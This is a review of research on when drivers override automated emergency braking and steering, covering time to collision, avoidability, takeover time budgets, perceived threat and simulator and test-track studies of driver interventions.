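# How time available and perceived threat change whether people override an automated system in a driving emergency

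## What overriding a car means, and how time, avoidability and threat are measured

Many cars can now brake on their own when their sensors detect a likely collision, and some can also steer around the obstacle. The driver usually still has a working wheel and pedals, and may disagree with the manoeuvre or not yet understand it. Turning the wheel at that point can correct an error by the system or spoil a manoeuvre that would have prevented a crash. Whether drivers interfere may depend on how many seconds they have, whether the collision can still be avoided, and how dangerous the situation looks to them. Studies differ in what they count as interfering.

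### What the driver can do

When a car suddenly brakes or swerves towards the next lane on its own, the driver can decide to let it act, or she can be too surprised to move, which looks the same from outside. She can also add to the car's action by braking harder or turning the wheel further in the same direction. Or she can work against it by holding the wheel straight, turning it back, or pressing the accelerator to cancel the braking.

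An override is a driver's input that replaces or opposes what the automated system is doing, whether or not the driver intended it. Steering against the system's swerve is clearly an override. Braking harder when the system is already braking adds to its action, so it is an override only if the driver's input replaces the system's, for instance because pressing the pedal switches the automation off.

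In a deliberate override, the driver acts after judging that the system is wrong or that they can do better. For example, the driver may have seen that the "obstacle" is a plastic bag and that the car is making a false intervention, which means braking or steering when there is no hazard. In reflexive interference, the driver opposes the system by gripping the wheel, stiffening or counter-steering before judging anything. Both can appear in the data as a wheel angle that differs from the one the system commanded.

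Legal texts differ on whether a reflex counts as overriding the car. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes technical rules under which many countries approve vehicles. Its *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers systems that assist with steering and speed over long stretches, defines "driver override" as any action by which the driver temporarily intervenes through the brake, transmission, accelerator or steering. Regulation No 152, which covers automatic emergency braking in cars, is narrower. It lets the driver take control at any time "through a conscious action", such as steering or flooring the accelerator. The corresponding rule for buses and lorries has the same wording in the version on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database. A driver who stiffens at the wheel by reflex has overridden the car under the broad definition, but perhaps not under the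 narrow one. The car measures torque and pedal position, which do not directly show whether the action was conscious. All of these rules describe "soft" protection, which the driver can override, rather than "hard" protection, which the driver cannot.

A takeover request is a signal from the automated system for the driver to resume control, so a driver who responds to it is complying with the system rather than overriding it. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes a simulator experiment in which the car gave no such signal. In every automated drive, the car followed a path that would end in a side collision with a motorcycle unless the driver intervened. The experimenters had told participants that the system was still in development and might detect objects wrongly, and that they needed to intervene when it behaved unsafely. A driver who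 steered away from the motorcycle was therefore overriding the car, probably deliberately. But she knew from the instructions that the car might be wrong, which most drivers don't know when their own car brakes.

### Who was driving a moment earlier

How a driver responds also depends on what she was doing before the emergency, which varies with the type of automation. The usual reference, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by the engineering association SAE International, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Automatic emergency braking falls outside this scale. It intervenes briefly in a hazardous situation, and under the taxonomy the person at the wheel remains the driver throughout. She probably has her hands on the wheel already and may have seen the hazard herself.

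At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the system is active, and the driver supervises. Under UNECE Regulation No 171, which covers these systems, the driver remains responsible at all times, and the car must check that the driver is still engaged by monitoring their hands, eyes or both.

Level 3, conditional automation, allows the driver to stop watching the road under defined conditions, but she must resume control when the system asks. An example is the automated lane keeping system for motorways. *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, a British government page that the Vehicle Certification Agency updated in May 2026, describes such a system as in primary control, performing the driving task instead of the driver. She can still override it at any time, but if she is reading when the car swerves, her first movement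 may well come before she sees what the car is avoiding.

### Time to collision, and a worked example

Time to collision (TTC) is the number of seconds until impact if speed and course stay the same. It equals the distance divided by the closing speed. Hayward introduced the measure in 1972, and according to *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026), it is the most commonly used metric of how critical a traffic situation is.

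TTC does not settle whether anyone can still prevent the crash. For that, engineers compute the latest moment at which a given manoeuvre would still work. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of such measures, calls this the time to manoeuvre, with "time to brake" and "time to steer" as special cases. The value is minus infinity if the manoeuvre can no longer prevent the collision. The largest value across the available manoeuvres is the time to react:

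time to react = max (time to brake, time to steer, …)

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle 30 m ahead has a time to collision (TTC) of 30 / 20 = 1.5 s. If it brakes hard, at 8 m/s², it needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m to stop. That leaves 5 m, which the car covers in 0.25 s before braking, so braking must start within that time to avoid a collision.

Steering leaves a little more time. Moving 2 m sideways at an acceleration of 5 m/s² takes √(2 × 2 / 5), or about 0.9 s, during which the car travels roughly 18 m. Steering can start as late as 0.6 s from now. The time to react is the larger of the two values, 0.6 s.

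A driver who needs 1 s to react can do neither in time. When her foot reaches the pedal, the obstacle is 10 m away, and full braking only lowers the impact speed from 20 to about 15.5 m/s. A system that brakes immediately stops 5 m short of the obstacle, so it can avoid a collision that the driver cannot.

A collision is avoidable if braking or steering can still prevent it, which depends on who is braking or steering. *Critical Zones for Comfortable Collision Avoidance with a Leading Vehicle* (2023) applies this kind of test to the driver. It first checks whether braking would stop the car with a safety margin left over. If not, it checks whether the front corner of the car could clear the vehicle ahead in the remaining distance. An imminent collision can still be avoidable. UNECE says a risk of imminent collision exists when braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot prevent the crash. The car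 in the example needs to brake at 6.7 m/s² or more, so it meets this definition while it can still stop.

The sidestep figure is a simplification. It assumes full sideways acceleration from the first instant and free space beside the obstacle, and it leaves out the steering needed to straighten the car afterwards. Real manoeuvres are likely to take longer. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) summarises a simulator study by Soudbakhsh, Eskandarian and Moreau (2011) in which the driver's first turn of the wheel triggered an automatic avoidance manoeuvre that lasted 1.13 s on average. With that duration, the car in the example would have to start steering within 0.37 s instead of 0.6 s. Drivers in the study took 0.7 s on average to recognise the obstacle and begin to steer, and the review also lists total delays of 0.8 to 1.0 s. One second is therefore at the slow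 end of these figures, but a driver who needs 0.7 s would also be too late.

The example also shows why time and avoidability are separate things to measure. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so situations with an identical TTC can differ in whether braking still helps. Here the TTC is 1.5 s in every row:

| Speed | Distance to obstacle | Stopping distance at 8 m/s² | Latest start for braking | Latest start for a 2 m sidestep |
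|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 15 m | 6 m | 0.9 s | 0.6 s |
| 20 m/s | 30 m | 25 m | 0.25 s | 0.6 s |
| 30 m/s | 45 m | 56 m | already too late | 0.6 s |

An experimenter can keep the TTC constant and make the collision harder to avoid by raising the speed or blocking the lane next to the obstacle. Either change may also make the situation look more dangerous, in which case the conditions differ in perceived threat as well as avoidability.

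### How much time drivers need and want

The time budget is the time between the first warning or system action and the moment by which the driver must act. If the car in the example warns its driver at 30 m, her budget is 0.6 s, although the TTC is 1.5 s. Studies of takeover requests often measure the budget up to the obstacle itself, or up to the point where the automation reaches its limits, so their budgets are longer than under this definition by the duration of the manoeuvre.

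Most of what researchers know about time budgets comes from these studies. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on drivers who resume control from conditional automation, and defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious input. Across 520 takeover cases that Zhang and colleagues collected in 2019, mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 s and averaged 2.72 s. Takeovers in real cars look faster. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 s for 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported. The distributions typically have a long tail of slow drivers, so a time budget that suits the average driver will be too short for a fair number of others.

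The studies in the review recommend budgets of 5 to 15 s. People tend to take over faster when they have less time. In an experiment by Gold and colleagues (2013), mean takeover time was 2.89 s with a budget of 7 s and 2.10 s with a budget of 5 s, although Clark and Feng (2017) found slightly slower takeovers under the shorter of their two budgets. Tight budgets are also associated with poorer control and overreaction. When the budget is very long, drivers may mistake the early request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore propose an inverted-U curve, in which takeovers improve as the budget grows beyond what the driver needs and then slowly get worse. The curve is a qualitative summary of the literature, and they call for experiments to quantify it.

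This research is of limited use for emergencies because of its time scale and its treatment of reflexes. The review classes time budgets of 8 s or less as highly urgent, whereas the driver in the worked example has less than one second. The review also excludes studies that measure takeover time only until the driver's hands return to the wheel, because that first movement seems to be largely reflexive and varies little between situations. This exclusion is sensible for studying takeover quality, but the excluded movement may be the one that matters most for overriding. Studies also generally detect the "first conscious input" as a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal position above 10%, and a startled driver could pass either threshold without making a conscious decision.

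What drivers want is more than what they need to avoid a crash. In a simulator, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, gave 57 drivers a fixed budget of 7 s. The car drove at 100 km/h, so the crash scene was about 194 m ahead when three beeps and a message asked the driver to take over and overtake it on the left. Each driver did this nine times, under three traffic densities and with three versions of a memory task to occupy them beforehand. Nobody had an accident. Even so, drivers generally wanted more time, and those who took longer to resume control wanted more of it. The fitted line was

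preferred budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 s

so that a driver who resumed control after 2 s would ask for nearly 8 s in total.

Results were best when 5 to 6 s remained after the driver had resumed control. Every driver had the same 7 s, so a long remainder meant that the driver had been quick. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of spare time from the benefit of being a quick driver or of having an easy road. Liang and colleagues state that their approach is mainly for situations that are not time-critical, and that in a sudden emergency the car should issue its request or take evasive action immediately.

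*A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* (2023) used shorter time budgets, comparing 3 s with 5 s for 40 drivers at 88 km/h in light and heavy traffic. Drivers reacted faster as the situation became more urgent, but the whole takeover, up to when they switched the automation back on, took longer. The experimenters ended any trial in which a collision occurred and deleted its data. This seriously limits the study's usefulness here, because the deleted trials include those in which the driver ran out of time.

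All of these drivers were obeying a request, so their data cannot show how many people would oppose a car that was already braking or steering. The data do give a rough idea of how long a person needs before they can make a considered response.

### Perceived threat

Perceived threat is how dangerous the driver judges the situation to be, which can differ from the danger computed from speed and distance. In the seven-second experiment, drivers reported more worry about an accident in denser traffic, even though the time budget was always the same. The time budget alone would not have predicted this difference. The smallest TTC during the takeover was also lower in dense traffic, so the computed danger was not constant either.

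Researchers usually measure perceived threat by asking drivers to rate it. After each event, Liang and colleagues had drivers rate the statement "I was worried about being involved in a traffic accident during the takeover process" from 1 to 5. By then the drivers knew that they had not crashed, which may have affected their ratings. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025) reports that perceived risk also rises and falls within a single event. Researchers cannot tell from one rating afterwards whether a driver was briefly frightened or mildly uneasy for a long time. For a driver who had 0.6 s to act, the relevant measure is how much threat they perceived at the moment they acted.

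Other methods try to track the feeling of being unsafe as it develops. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) lists sliders, handheld buttons and a sensor that measures how hard a participant presses with a finger. During critical events in a simulator, peak finger force agreed well with the ratings participants gave afterwards. These inputs are still subjective and open to bias. They also occupy a hand, which is a problem in an experiment about whether people grab the wheel. The paper's alternative, software that reads facial expressions, did not detect the feeling.

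Researchers can also estimate perceived threat with a model. *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* (2023) treats perceived risk as the difficulty of avoiding a potential collision, which it computes from the gap between the car's current velocity and the nearest velocities that would be safe. On this view, a driver should feel more threatened as a collision becomes harder to avoid. The same paper notes that the minimum TTC at which drivers brake at the last moment can indicate their threshold of perceived risk. This is reasonable in ordinary driving research but circular in research on overriding, because threat inferred from a driver's braking cannot then be used to explain why she braked.

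### The claim under test

The claim is that drivers resist an automated system more when the collision can still be avoided and they have time to judge, that their resistance changes when time is short and the collision is inevitable, and that perceived danger alters both effects. As the worked example shows, "inevitable" needs qualifying, since a system usually intervenes late because it can still do something the driver cannot.

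Experiments would support the claim if the share of drivers who deliberately override grew with the time budget while they could still avoid the collision themselves, and fell once they could not. Ideally, experimenters would vary time and avoidability separately, because shortening the time usually makes the collision harder to avoid. Perceived threat would have to act as a moderator, meaning that it changes the size or direction of the time budget's effect. The difference in override rates between long and short budgets would have to be larger, smaller or reversed among frightened drivers, so finding only that they override more often would not be enough.

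The claim would be weakened if drivers overrode equally often with one second and with five, or if avoidability made no difference at a fixed time budget. A drop in overriding at short budgets is hard to interpret, because a driver who has not moved after 0.6 s has not had time to judge the car's decision and so cannot be said to have accepted it. Reflexive interference might even increase as the time becomes too short for a deliberate override. Counting every steering input would then show steady or rising resistance, while counting only conscious interventions would suggest that drivers had given way to the car. Comparing experiments therefore requires knowing how much time the driver had, whether the collision was avoidable and by whom, how the researchers measured threat (if they did), what share of people overrode, and which movements the researchers counted as an override.

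## What makes a driver brake or swerve in an emergency

When a car intervenes, the driver may already have seen the hazard and be about to brake, or to steer in a different direction from the car. How drivers react without assistance is therefore a good guide to how they will brake or steer during an intervention.

### From a growing image to a decision

A driver does not see distance and closing speed as numbers. She sees an image that gets bigger. An obstacle of width W at distance D fills a visual angle of roughly W / D. If the gap closes at speed v, the angle grows at a rate of W × v / D², and researchers call this growth looming. Dividing the growth rate by the angle removes the width of the obstacle:

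growth rate / visual angle = v / D = 1 / TTC

The image's relative rate of growth is therefore the inverse of the time to collision, so a driver could estimate that time without knowing the distance or the speed. The image grows very slowly at first. If the gap to a car 1.8 m wide closes at 20 m/s, the car's image grows by about 0.14 degrees per second at 120 m, 0.6 at 60 m and 2.3 at 30 m. People do not notice growth below a certain rate, which is one reason they are slow to realise that a distant car has braked.

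After noticing the growth, a driver still has to decide what to do and then move. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated driver that goes through all of these steps. In one run, two cars travel at 15 m/s, 1.5 s apart, and the one in front brakes hard. The simulated driver takes 0.6 s to perceive the braking. Over the next 0.6 s, evidence accumulates that carrying on as before will end in a collision. Once the evidence passes a threshold, the driver chooses a new plan, here emergency braking. Moving the foot from the accelerator to the brake takes another 0.2 s, so the car begins to slow 1.4 s after the car in front starts braking.

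In this account, drivers react faster in more urgent situations because the evidence builds up faster. At 25 m/s and a gap of 1 s, the simulated driver perceives the braking after 0.2 s. But brake response times level off at about 1 s for the shortest gaps, since even strong evidence takes time to accumulate. Schumann and colleagues note that the human data do not extend to gaps as short as 0.5 s, where the simulated driver sometimes crashed, so this lower limit is partly untested.

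### Why taking the wheel early did not prevent crashes

*Coming Back into the Loop* (Louw, Markkula and colleagues, 2017) distinguished when drivers take control from when they start to avoid a crash. In a simulator, 75 drivers let the car drive itself along a motorway at 70 mph (113 km/h). For 100 s before each event, some could see the road normally, while others saw it through light fog or not at all. Two of the five groups also had a task to do. The view then cleared, and a flashing symbol prompted drivers to watch the road and intervene if they thought it necessary. In two of the six events, the car ahead began braking at 5 m/s² three seconds later. Drivers could avoid the collision, but anyone who had not acted within 3 s of the braking starting would crash.

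Drivers responded in 149 of 150 cases. This is a very high rate of overriding in the broad sense, but the symbol was an invitation to step in, so the rate is weak evidence that drivers resist automation. Louw and colleagues calculated the danger from speed and distance and do not report how threatened the drivers felt.

They analysed 124 of the cases, of which 16 ended in a crash. In all 16, the driver began to avoid the collision only after the inverse TTC had passed about 0.3 per second, which means the TTC had fallen below about 3.3 s. The car ahead was still slowing down, so the drivers had even less time than that before impact. For example, a 33 m gap closing at 10 m/s gives a TTC of 3.3 s, but if the car ahead keeps braking at 5 m/s², the impact comes after little more than 2 s.

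Some drivers started their manoeuvre as late as those who crashed but still avoided a collision. The choice of manoeuvre also mattered. Every driver who crashed had only braked, and no one hit the car ahead in the 88 cases in which drivers steered, with or without braking first (most people appear in two cases). This comparison may make steering look safer than it was, because the researchers excluded 11 cases in which drivers steered while braking so hard that they skidded. All the crashes happened in the first of the two critical events, so experience probably helped drivers in the second.

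Take-over time, by contrast, did not predict who crashed. Louw and colleagues measured it from when the view cleared until the driver switched off the automation by pressing a button, braking or turning the wheel more than 2 degrees. Drivers who had seen the road throughout took over after 3.7 s on average, and those whose view had been hidden by heavy fog, without a task, after 4.5 s. Yet the groups did not differ significantly in when they began to avoid the collision, which was 4.7 to 5.1 s on average. Drivers with a clear view often took over early and then drove on until the car ahead became a threat, while those who had seen nothing tended to take over later and act almost at once. Drivers also often touched the wheel or brake without starting an evasive manoeuvre.

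The developing danger seems to have triggered the manoeuvre. Looming probably contributed, but drivers could also see the brake lights and hear a collision alarm, so the experiment cannot show how much looming contributed by itself.

### Braking first, and the disputed U-shape

The driver mainly steered in 68 of the 124 cases, mainly braked in 36, and braked and then steered in 20. Steering this often is unusual. Schneider and Huestegge (2019), in *Interaction of oculomotor and manual behavior*, review earlier work in which drivers often preferred to brake, sometimes even where steering might have worked better. According to Malaterre (1989), in *What Does a Driver in Emergency Situation*, people in simulated emergencies preferred to brake first, and then swerve in front of or behind the obstacle if that still seemed necessary.

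Braking first makes sense when the driver does not know what the other car will do next, because it lowers the impact speed and keeps her car in its lane while she finds out. But at higher speeds, braking first may use up the time in which a swerve would have worked. Lechner and Malaterre (1991), in *Emergency Manuever Experimentation Using a Driving Simulator*, confronted 49 drivers with an unexpected emergency at a junction. Most braked, and only one in five avoided the collision. Lechner and Malaterre concluded that more would have avoided it if more of them had swerved.

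The time available may affect which manoeuvre a driver chooses. Schneider and Huestegge describe a U-shaped relation, in which swerving becomes more likely when the time to collision is below 1.8 s or above 2.2 s. They attribute this finding to work by Malaterre and Lechner and by Weber and Färber. The original experiments support the increase below 1.8 s better than the increase above 2.2 s.

*Looking for an out* (Johnson, Engström and colleagues, 2025) summarises the 1991 experiment in more detail. The experiment used TTCs of 2.0, 2.4 and 2.8 s, so it had no condition below 1.8 s. Drivers who had more time were more likely to brake without steering, which is hard to reconcile with a second rise in swerving. In *Driver Reactions in Critical Crossing Situations* (Weber and Färber, 2015), 64 people drove a real car through simulated traffic, in which another car twice took their right of way.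 Less time made them more likely to swerve "into danger", meaning in the direction the other car was moving. *Standardreaktionen in kritischen Fahrsituationen* (standard reactions in critical driving situations; Weber, 2015), a dissertation that probably draws on the same experiment, also reports a trend in one direction, with drivers swerving more and relying less on braking alone as the time shrank.

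A U-shape could still arise from counting two manoeuvres together. Drivers with little time tend to swerve in front of the crossing car, often without braking. Those with more time may brake and then steer behind it. Weber saw drivers swerve opposite to the other car's direction of travel only after they had braked. The evidence for 1.8 and 2.2 s as turning points is therefore weak, and the figures come from junctions. In rear-end conflicts the trend may even be reversed. Johnson and colleagues cite an analysis of real traffic by Sarkar and colleagues (2021), in which drivers tended to prefer braking when the TTC was low by the time they noticed the hazard.

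### Finding a way out

If time alone decided the matter, drivers with the same time should do about equally well. Johnson and colleagues tested this with 64 drivers in a simulator with a fixed base. After about 13 minutes of ordinary driving at 40 mph (about 65 km/h), an oncoming car began to drift into the driver's lane, 5.15 s before the two would collide. Each driver experienced this once, and the experimenters varied only the path of the other car:

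| Path of the oncoming car | Way out | Drivers who avoided a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Steep: continues across the lane | Towards the centre of the road | 19 of 21 |
| Medium: heads straight for the driver | None that is clear at the time | 3 of 22 |
| Shallow: stays near the centre line | Slightly towards the edge of the road | 20 of 21 |

Drivers could physically have avoided every collision. In the medium condition, steering towards the centre without braking would have avoided it, and the three drivers who escaped did this, though two of them then ran off the road. But if the oncoming car had returned to its own lane, the same swerve would probably have caused a crash. Johnson and colleagues warn against judging such choices with hindsight. The same caution applies to overrides, because an input that turned out badly may have been reasonable given what the driver could see.

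Johnson and colleagues computed the positions that a driver's car could reach at each moment without hitting the other car, whatever the other car might reasonably do. This safe area disappeared and then reappeared in the steep and shallow conditions, but in the medium condition it did not return. About half of the drivers in the medium condition steered towards the edge of the road at some point, and many of them then steered towards the centre instead.

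The timing of the drivers' first reaction, usually lifting the foot off the accelerator, did not differ significantly between conditions. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this reaction is a preparatory reflex that comes before the driver has fully assessed the situation. The braking or steering that followed did depend on the path, and usually came 3.5 to 4 s after the drift began. In Lechner and Malaterre's more abrupt emergency, it took around 1 s.

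Johnson and colleagues attribute the crashes in the medium condition to uncertainty about where the other car would go. This explanation is plausible, but they did not ask drivers how uncertain or threatened they felt. The safe area also depends on assumptions about what drivers expect, such as that the other car will not swerve further across the lane. The medium path probably required a larger sideways move than the other two, so the task may also have been harder for physical reasons.

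With their model, Schumann and colleagues can remove uncertainty without changing the paths. The model is based on active inference, a theory in which an agent chooses the actions it expects to lead to the observations it prefers. The simulated driver's preferences include staying in lane, keeping up speed, avoiding harsh braking or steering and, above all, not crashing. It predicts many ways the other car might move, at first giving more weight to those that follow the rules of the road. When its current plan looks bad for long enough, the driver compares a limited number of new plans and picks the best.

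In 64 runs of each condition, the model reproduced the human pattern. It crashed in 82% of runs on the medium path, where 86% of people crashed, and it rarely crashed on the other two paths. When Schumann and colleagues removed the random variation from its predictions about the other car, it avoided every collision. When they had it compare ten times as many plans, the crash rate on the medium path fell to 52%. Within the model, both uncertainty and limited planning contribute to the crashes.

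The researchers tuned the model by hand to reproduce these data, so the fit is not independent evidence. Several of the researchers, including some who ran the human experiment, work for Waymo, which develops driverless cars. A stronger test used a Canadian simulator experiment by Ziraldo and colleagues, in which another car turned right into the driver's path. Without further tuning, the model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 s of the human ones, and it mostly crashed in the same variant of the scenario as people did. It crashed slightly less often than people in that variant, perhaps because about a tenth of the human drivers never visibly reacted. The model was less accurate at predicting when people would steer. On the shallow path, it typically turned the wheel at least half a second later than they did. Its reaction times also varied less than people's throughout.

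*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) accounts for differences between drivers more directly. Its simulated driver pursues goals under human limits, which include misjudging distances, acting with a delay and being averse to looming. The model represents this aversion as a penalty of c × tanh(1 / TTC), where TTC is the time to collision, c is how strongly the particular driver reacts to an approaching object, and tanh levels off at 1. The model updates these limits from the driver's own inputs during the first seconds after a takeover. In a study with 41 drivers, it anticipated more of the hazardous takeovers than non-adaptive versions did, and anticipated them earlier.

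### What to expect when the car acts first

None of these experiments included a car that braked or steered by itself to avoid the hazard, so the accounts provide only predictions about how drivers would behave in such a car.

Drivers should rarely oppose automatic braking, because most would brake too, but it may not reassure them. In the earlier example, a car at 20 m/s brakes immediately and stops 5 m short of the obstacle. Its TTC first falls from 1.5 s to about 1.1 s, and only then rises. For well over a second, a driver who relies on looming sees the danger grow, even though the car is braking hard enough to stop in time. She keeps accumulating evidence for responding herself, probably by pressing the brake but possibly by swerving.

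Automatic steering is more likely than automatic braking to conflict with what the driver is doing. The driver may be braking with the wheel held straight, or may have chosen a different gap to steer through. If there is no clear way out, the driver may steer against the system at first and then, a moment later, steer with it.

When a driver has less than about a second to react, any opposition to the car's action would probably be reflexive or follow from a plan she had begun to form before the car acted. If first reactions come before any assessment of the situation, reflexive interference should depend little on whether the collision is avoidable. Avoidability should matter more for deliberate overrides, since these require the driver to believe she has a better option.

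In Sun and colleagues' model, the penalty rises from 0.29 × c at a TTC of 3.3 s to 0.96 × c at 0.5 s, where c reflects the driver's sensitivity to looming. The difference in penalty between a very sensitive driver and a less sensitive one therefore more than triples. If sensitivity to looming is a fair stand-in for perceived threat, frightened and calm drivers should behave most differently in the last second before impact.

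## The car handles the emergency and the driver may step in

A car may detect a hazard, choose a manoeuvre that will work and carry it out without asking the driver for anything. If she has working pedals and several seconds to spare, she can judge the manoeuvre and replace it with her own. The claim predicts that deliberate overrides will be most common in this situation. In experiments of this kind, drivers overrode from 6% to more than 60% of manoeuvres, so having time to judge cannot fully explain whether they override.

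### A cardboard box on a test track

The low figure comes from *Do you trust me?* (2023), a study by researchers at Virginia Tech and Ford. It used the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a person does the work of a machine that is not yet available. Thirty-six participants took turns in the driver's seat of a Ford Edge that seemed to drive itself, while an experimenter in the back seat steered with a second set of controls. Participants knew the experimenter was there, but the researchers had told them the second set of controls was for stepping in for safety and supporting the automation if needed.

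Each participant first spent about two hours on public roads, switching 20 times between manual driving, partial automation and conditional automation. They learned that under conditional automation they could take their eyes off the road, their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals, and that pressing the brake would switch the automation off. The drive then moved to a test track. On the second lap, another car pulled in front and drove two seconds ahead at 45 mph (20 m/s), hiding a cardboard box that lay in the lane. About 78 m before the box, either the participant's car braked and the lead car swerved, or the other way round. There was no warning or takeover request.

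At 20 m/s, a box 78 m away is 3.9 s away. Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example, if the car had done nothing, the driver could have waited about 2.7 s before braking hard or 3 s before swerving quickly. Either the driver or the car could therefore avoid the collision. The paper gives a mean headway to the box of only 1.5 s at the start of the manoeuvre, which is 30 m at this speed and does not fit the paper's own distances. The car braked at about 0.3 g (3 m/s²), so it needed almost 70 m to stop. The researchers planned for it to stop 9 m short of the box, which is possible from 78 m but not from 30 m. The 1.5 s may be a mix-up with the time between the start of the analysed recording and the start of the manoeuvre, which averaged 1.8 s for braking and 1.2 s for swerving.

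Two of the 34 participants with usable video (6%) overrode the car, one when it braked and one when it swerved. Both pressed the brake, and nobody used the cancel button. The driver in the braking car pressed the pedal after 3.0 s and then steered around the box, perhaps copying the lead car. The driver in the swerving car moved a foot towards the brake after 0.2 s and a hand towards the wheel after 0.46 s, but pressed the pedal only after 2.3 s. The foot movement came too early to be a considered response to the swerve, so this override may have begun as a reflex and become deliberate about two seconds later. Both drivers stopped safely.

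Far more drivers got ready to act than intervened. Eleven reached for the steering wheel, six in the braking car and five in the swerving one. Counting reaching as resistance would raise the resistance rate from 6% to 32%. The researchers counted an intervention only when the driver cancelled the automation with the brake or the button, so they would not have counted a driver who gripped the wheel and pulled against the swerve.

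The researchers conclude that most participants trusted the car after a couple of hours. They inferred this from the lack of interventions rather than from a questionnaire, citing earlier studies in which people who trusted automation took over later or not at all. But participants may have had other reasons not to intervene. The experimenters had told them that the test-track laps would let them experience every manoeuvre the system could perform, so they may have thought a sudden swerve was planned. A person in the back seat also had a brake pedal. Everyone had the same two hours of practice, so the study cannot show whether practice made a difference.

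Nobody rated how threatening the situation felt, but the threat was probably mild. The obstacle was a cardboard box, and braking at 3 m/s² was enough to avoid it. The collision was not imminent under the UNECE definition. The sample is also small. With two overrides among 34 people, the true override rate could plausibly be anything from about 1% to 20%.

### Braking for a car that cuts in

In *Driver-initiated take-overs during critical braking maneuvers in automated driving*, Becker, Brandenburg and Thüring (2022) ran two simulator studies with a total of 100 people. The automated car braked sharply, and drivers could take over without being asked to. The researchers first raised or lowered drivers' trust by giving them more or less reliable automation. They then varied the danger by changing time headway, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the car's own speed, and traction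 usage, which is how much of the tyres' available grip the braking takes up.

In *Do you trust me?*, drivers intervened in 15.7 to 25.5% of cases when the car braked for a vehicle that had cut in, at headways between 0.31 and 0.05 s. At 30 m/s, those headways would be gaps of about 9 m and 1.5 m.

Drivers were more likely to take over when the headway was short and when their trust in the automation was low. Traction usage affected the probability only in combination with these two factors. A short headway immediately makes the situation look dangerous, but it does not determine how long the driver has to act. Two cars driving at the same speed with a headway of 0.3 s will not collide until one of them changes speed, and braking by the rear car widens the gap. The headway result may therefore be about perceived threat as much as about time, so the increase in overriding at short headways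 does not necessarily contradict the claim.

Some of these interventions ended in collisions. Becker and colleagues found that rear-end collisions were more common at higher traction usage, probably because a driver who presses the brake pedal can replace strong braking with weaker braking. From 20 m/s, a car stops in 25 m at 8 m/s² but needs 40 m at 5 m/s². If the automation is already using most of the available grip, the driver can easily lengthen the stop but hardly shorten it, even if she agrees that the car should brake.

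Automatic swerves can go wrong in a similar way when the driver takes over. Roche, Becker and Thüring (2022) studied 60 drivers who took over during a critical automated lane change in a simulator. According to the summary in *Do you trust me?*, the drivers tended to leave their lane unsafely or hit an obstacle. Because the experiment required them to intervene, it cannot show how many would have chosen to.

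### When the driver has a different plan

Drivers override far more often when the car responds to a hazard by ending the journey. An automated car that cannot continue may perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, usually stopping in its lane or on the hard shoulder. Karakaya's *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles* (2024) reprints an experiment on these manoeuvres that he and Klaus Bengler published in 2021, and a follow-up from 2023.

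In the 2021 experiment, 56 people with an average age of 26 sat in a moving-base simulator and did a task on a handheld device while the car drove itself at 80 km/h in the right-hand lane of a three-lane motorway. A stranded car with flashing hazard lights stood 200 m ahead, at a time to collision of 9 s. Two beeps and a spoken message, lasting about 3 s in total, then announced what the car would do. The car then either stopped in its lane or moved to the hard shoulder and stopped. Every driver experienced both manoeuvres within 25 minutes. The experimenters had told the drivers that they did not need to act.

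Drivers had a time budget of almost 8 s from the start of the announcement, and both they and the car could avoid the collision. Of the 28 drivers who were free to intervene, 14 (50%) overrode the stop in the lane, 13 (46%) overrode the move to the hard shoulder, and 20 (71%) overrode at least one of the two. The common summary that more than half of the drivers intervened is based on the 71%. Because that figure covers two chances to intervene, it is fairer to compare the separate rates of 46% and 50% with the 6% in the test-track study.

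Even these figures are slightly low, because Karakaya and Bengler counted two drivers as not intervening who had spotted the stranded car and taken over before the announcement of the move to the hard shoulder. Counting them as intervening raises the rate for that manoeuvre to 54%. The other 28 participants had their pedals disabled and met strong resistance at the wheel, but 57% of them still intervened at least once.

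Most of these overrides were probably deliberate. Any pedal input or small steering deviation counted as an override. But among drivers who were free to intervene, the first intervention came an average of 6.3 s after the announcement began, long after a startle would have passed. Nearly all who intervened steered left to overtake the stranded car. When the researchers asked for reasons, drivers cited disagreement with the car's strategy in 67% of answers and a lack of trust in the automation in only 13%.

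The disagreement is understandable, because a driver whose car has stopped behind an obstacle on a motorway has to pull out from a standstill into fast traffic. In an earlier video survey by Karakaya and colleagues, 49 people watched a car in the right-hand lane deal with an obstacle. Of these, 12% considered stopping in the lane the safest manoeuvre, while 51% chose moving left. A later study in the thesis found that surrounding drivers also coped worst with a car that stopped in its own lane. The automation was correct in that it would hit nothing, but a competent driver might well have chosen differently.

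Drivers here opposed automatic braking more often than the previous section predicted. That prediction assumed that the driver was about to brake anyway. With 9 s left, she is more likely to be thinking about overtaking, so automatic braking interferes with that as much as a swerve to the right does.

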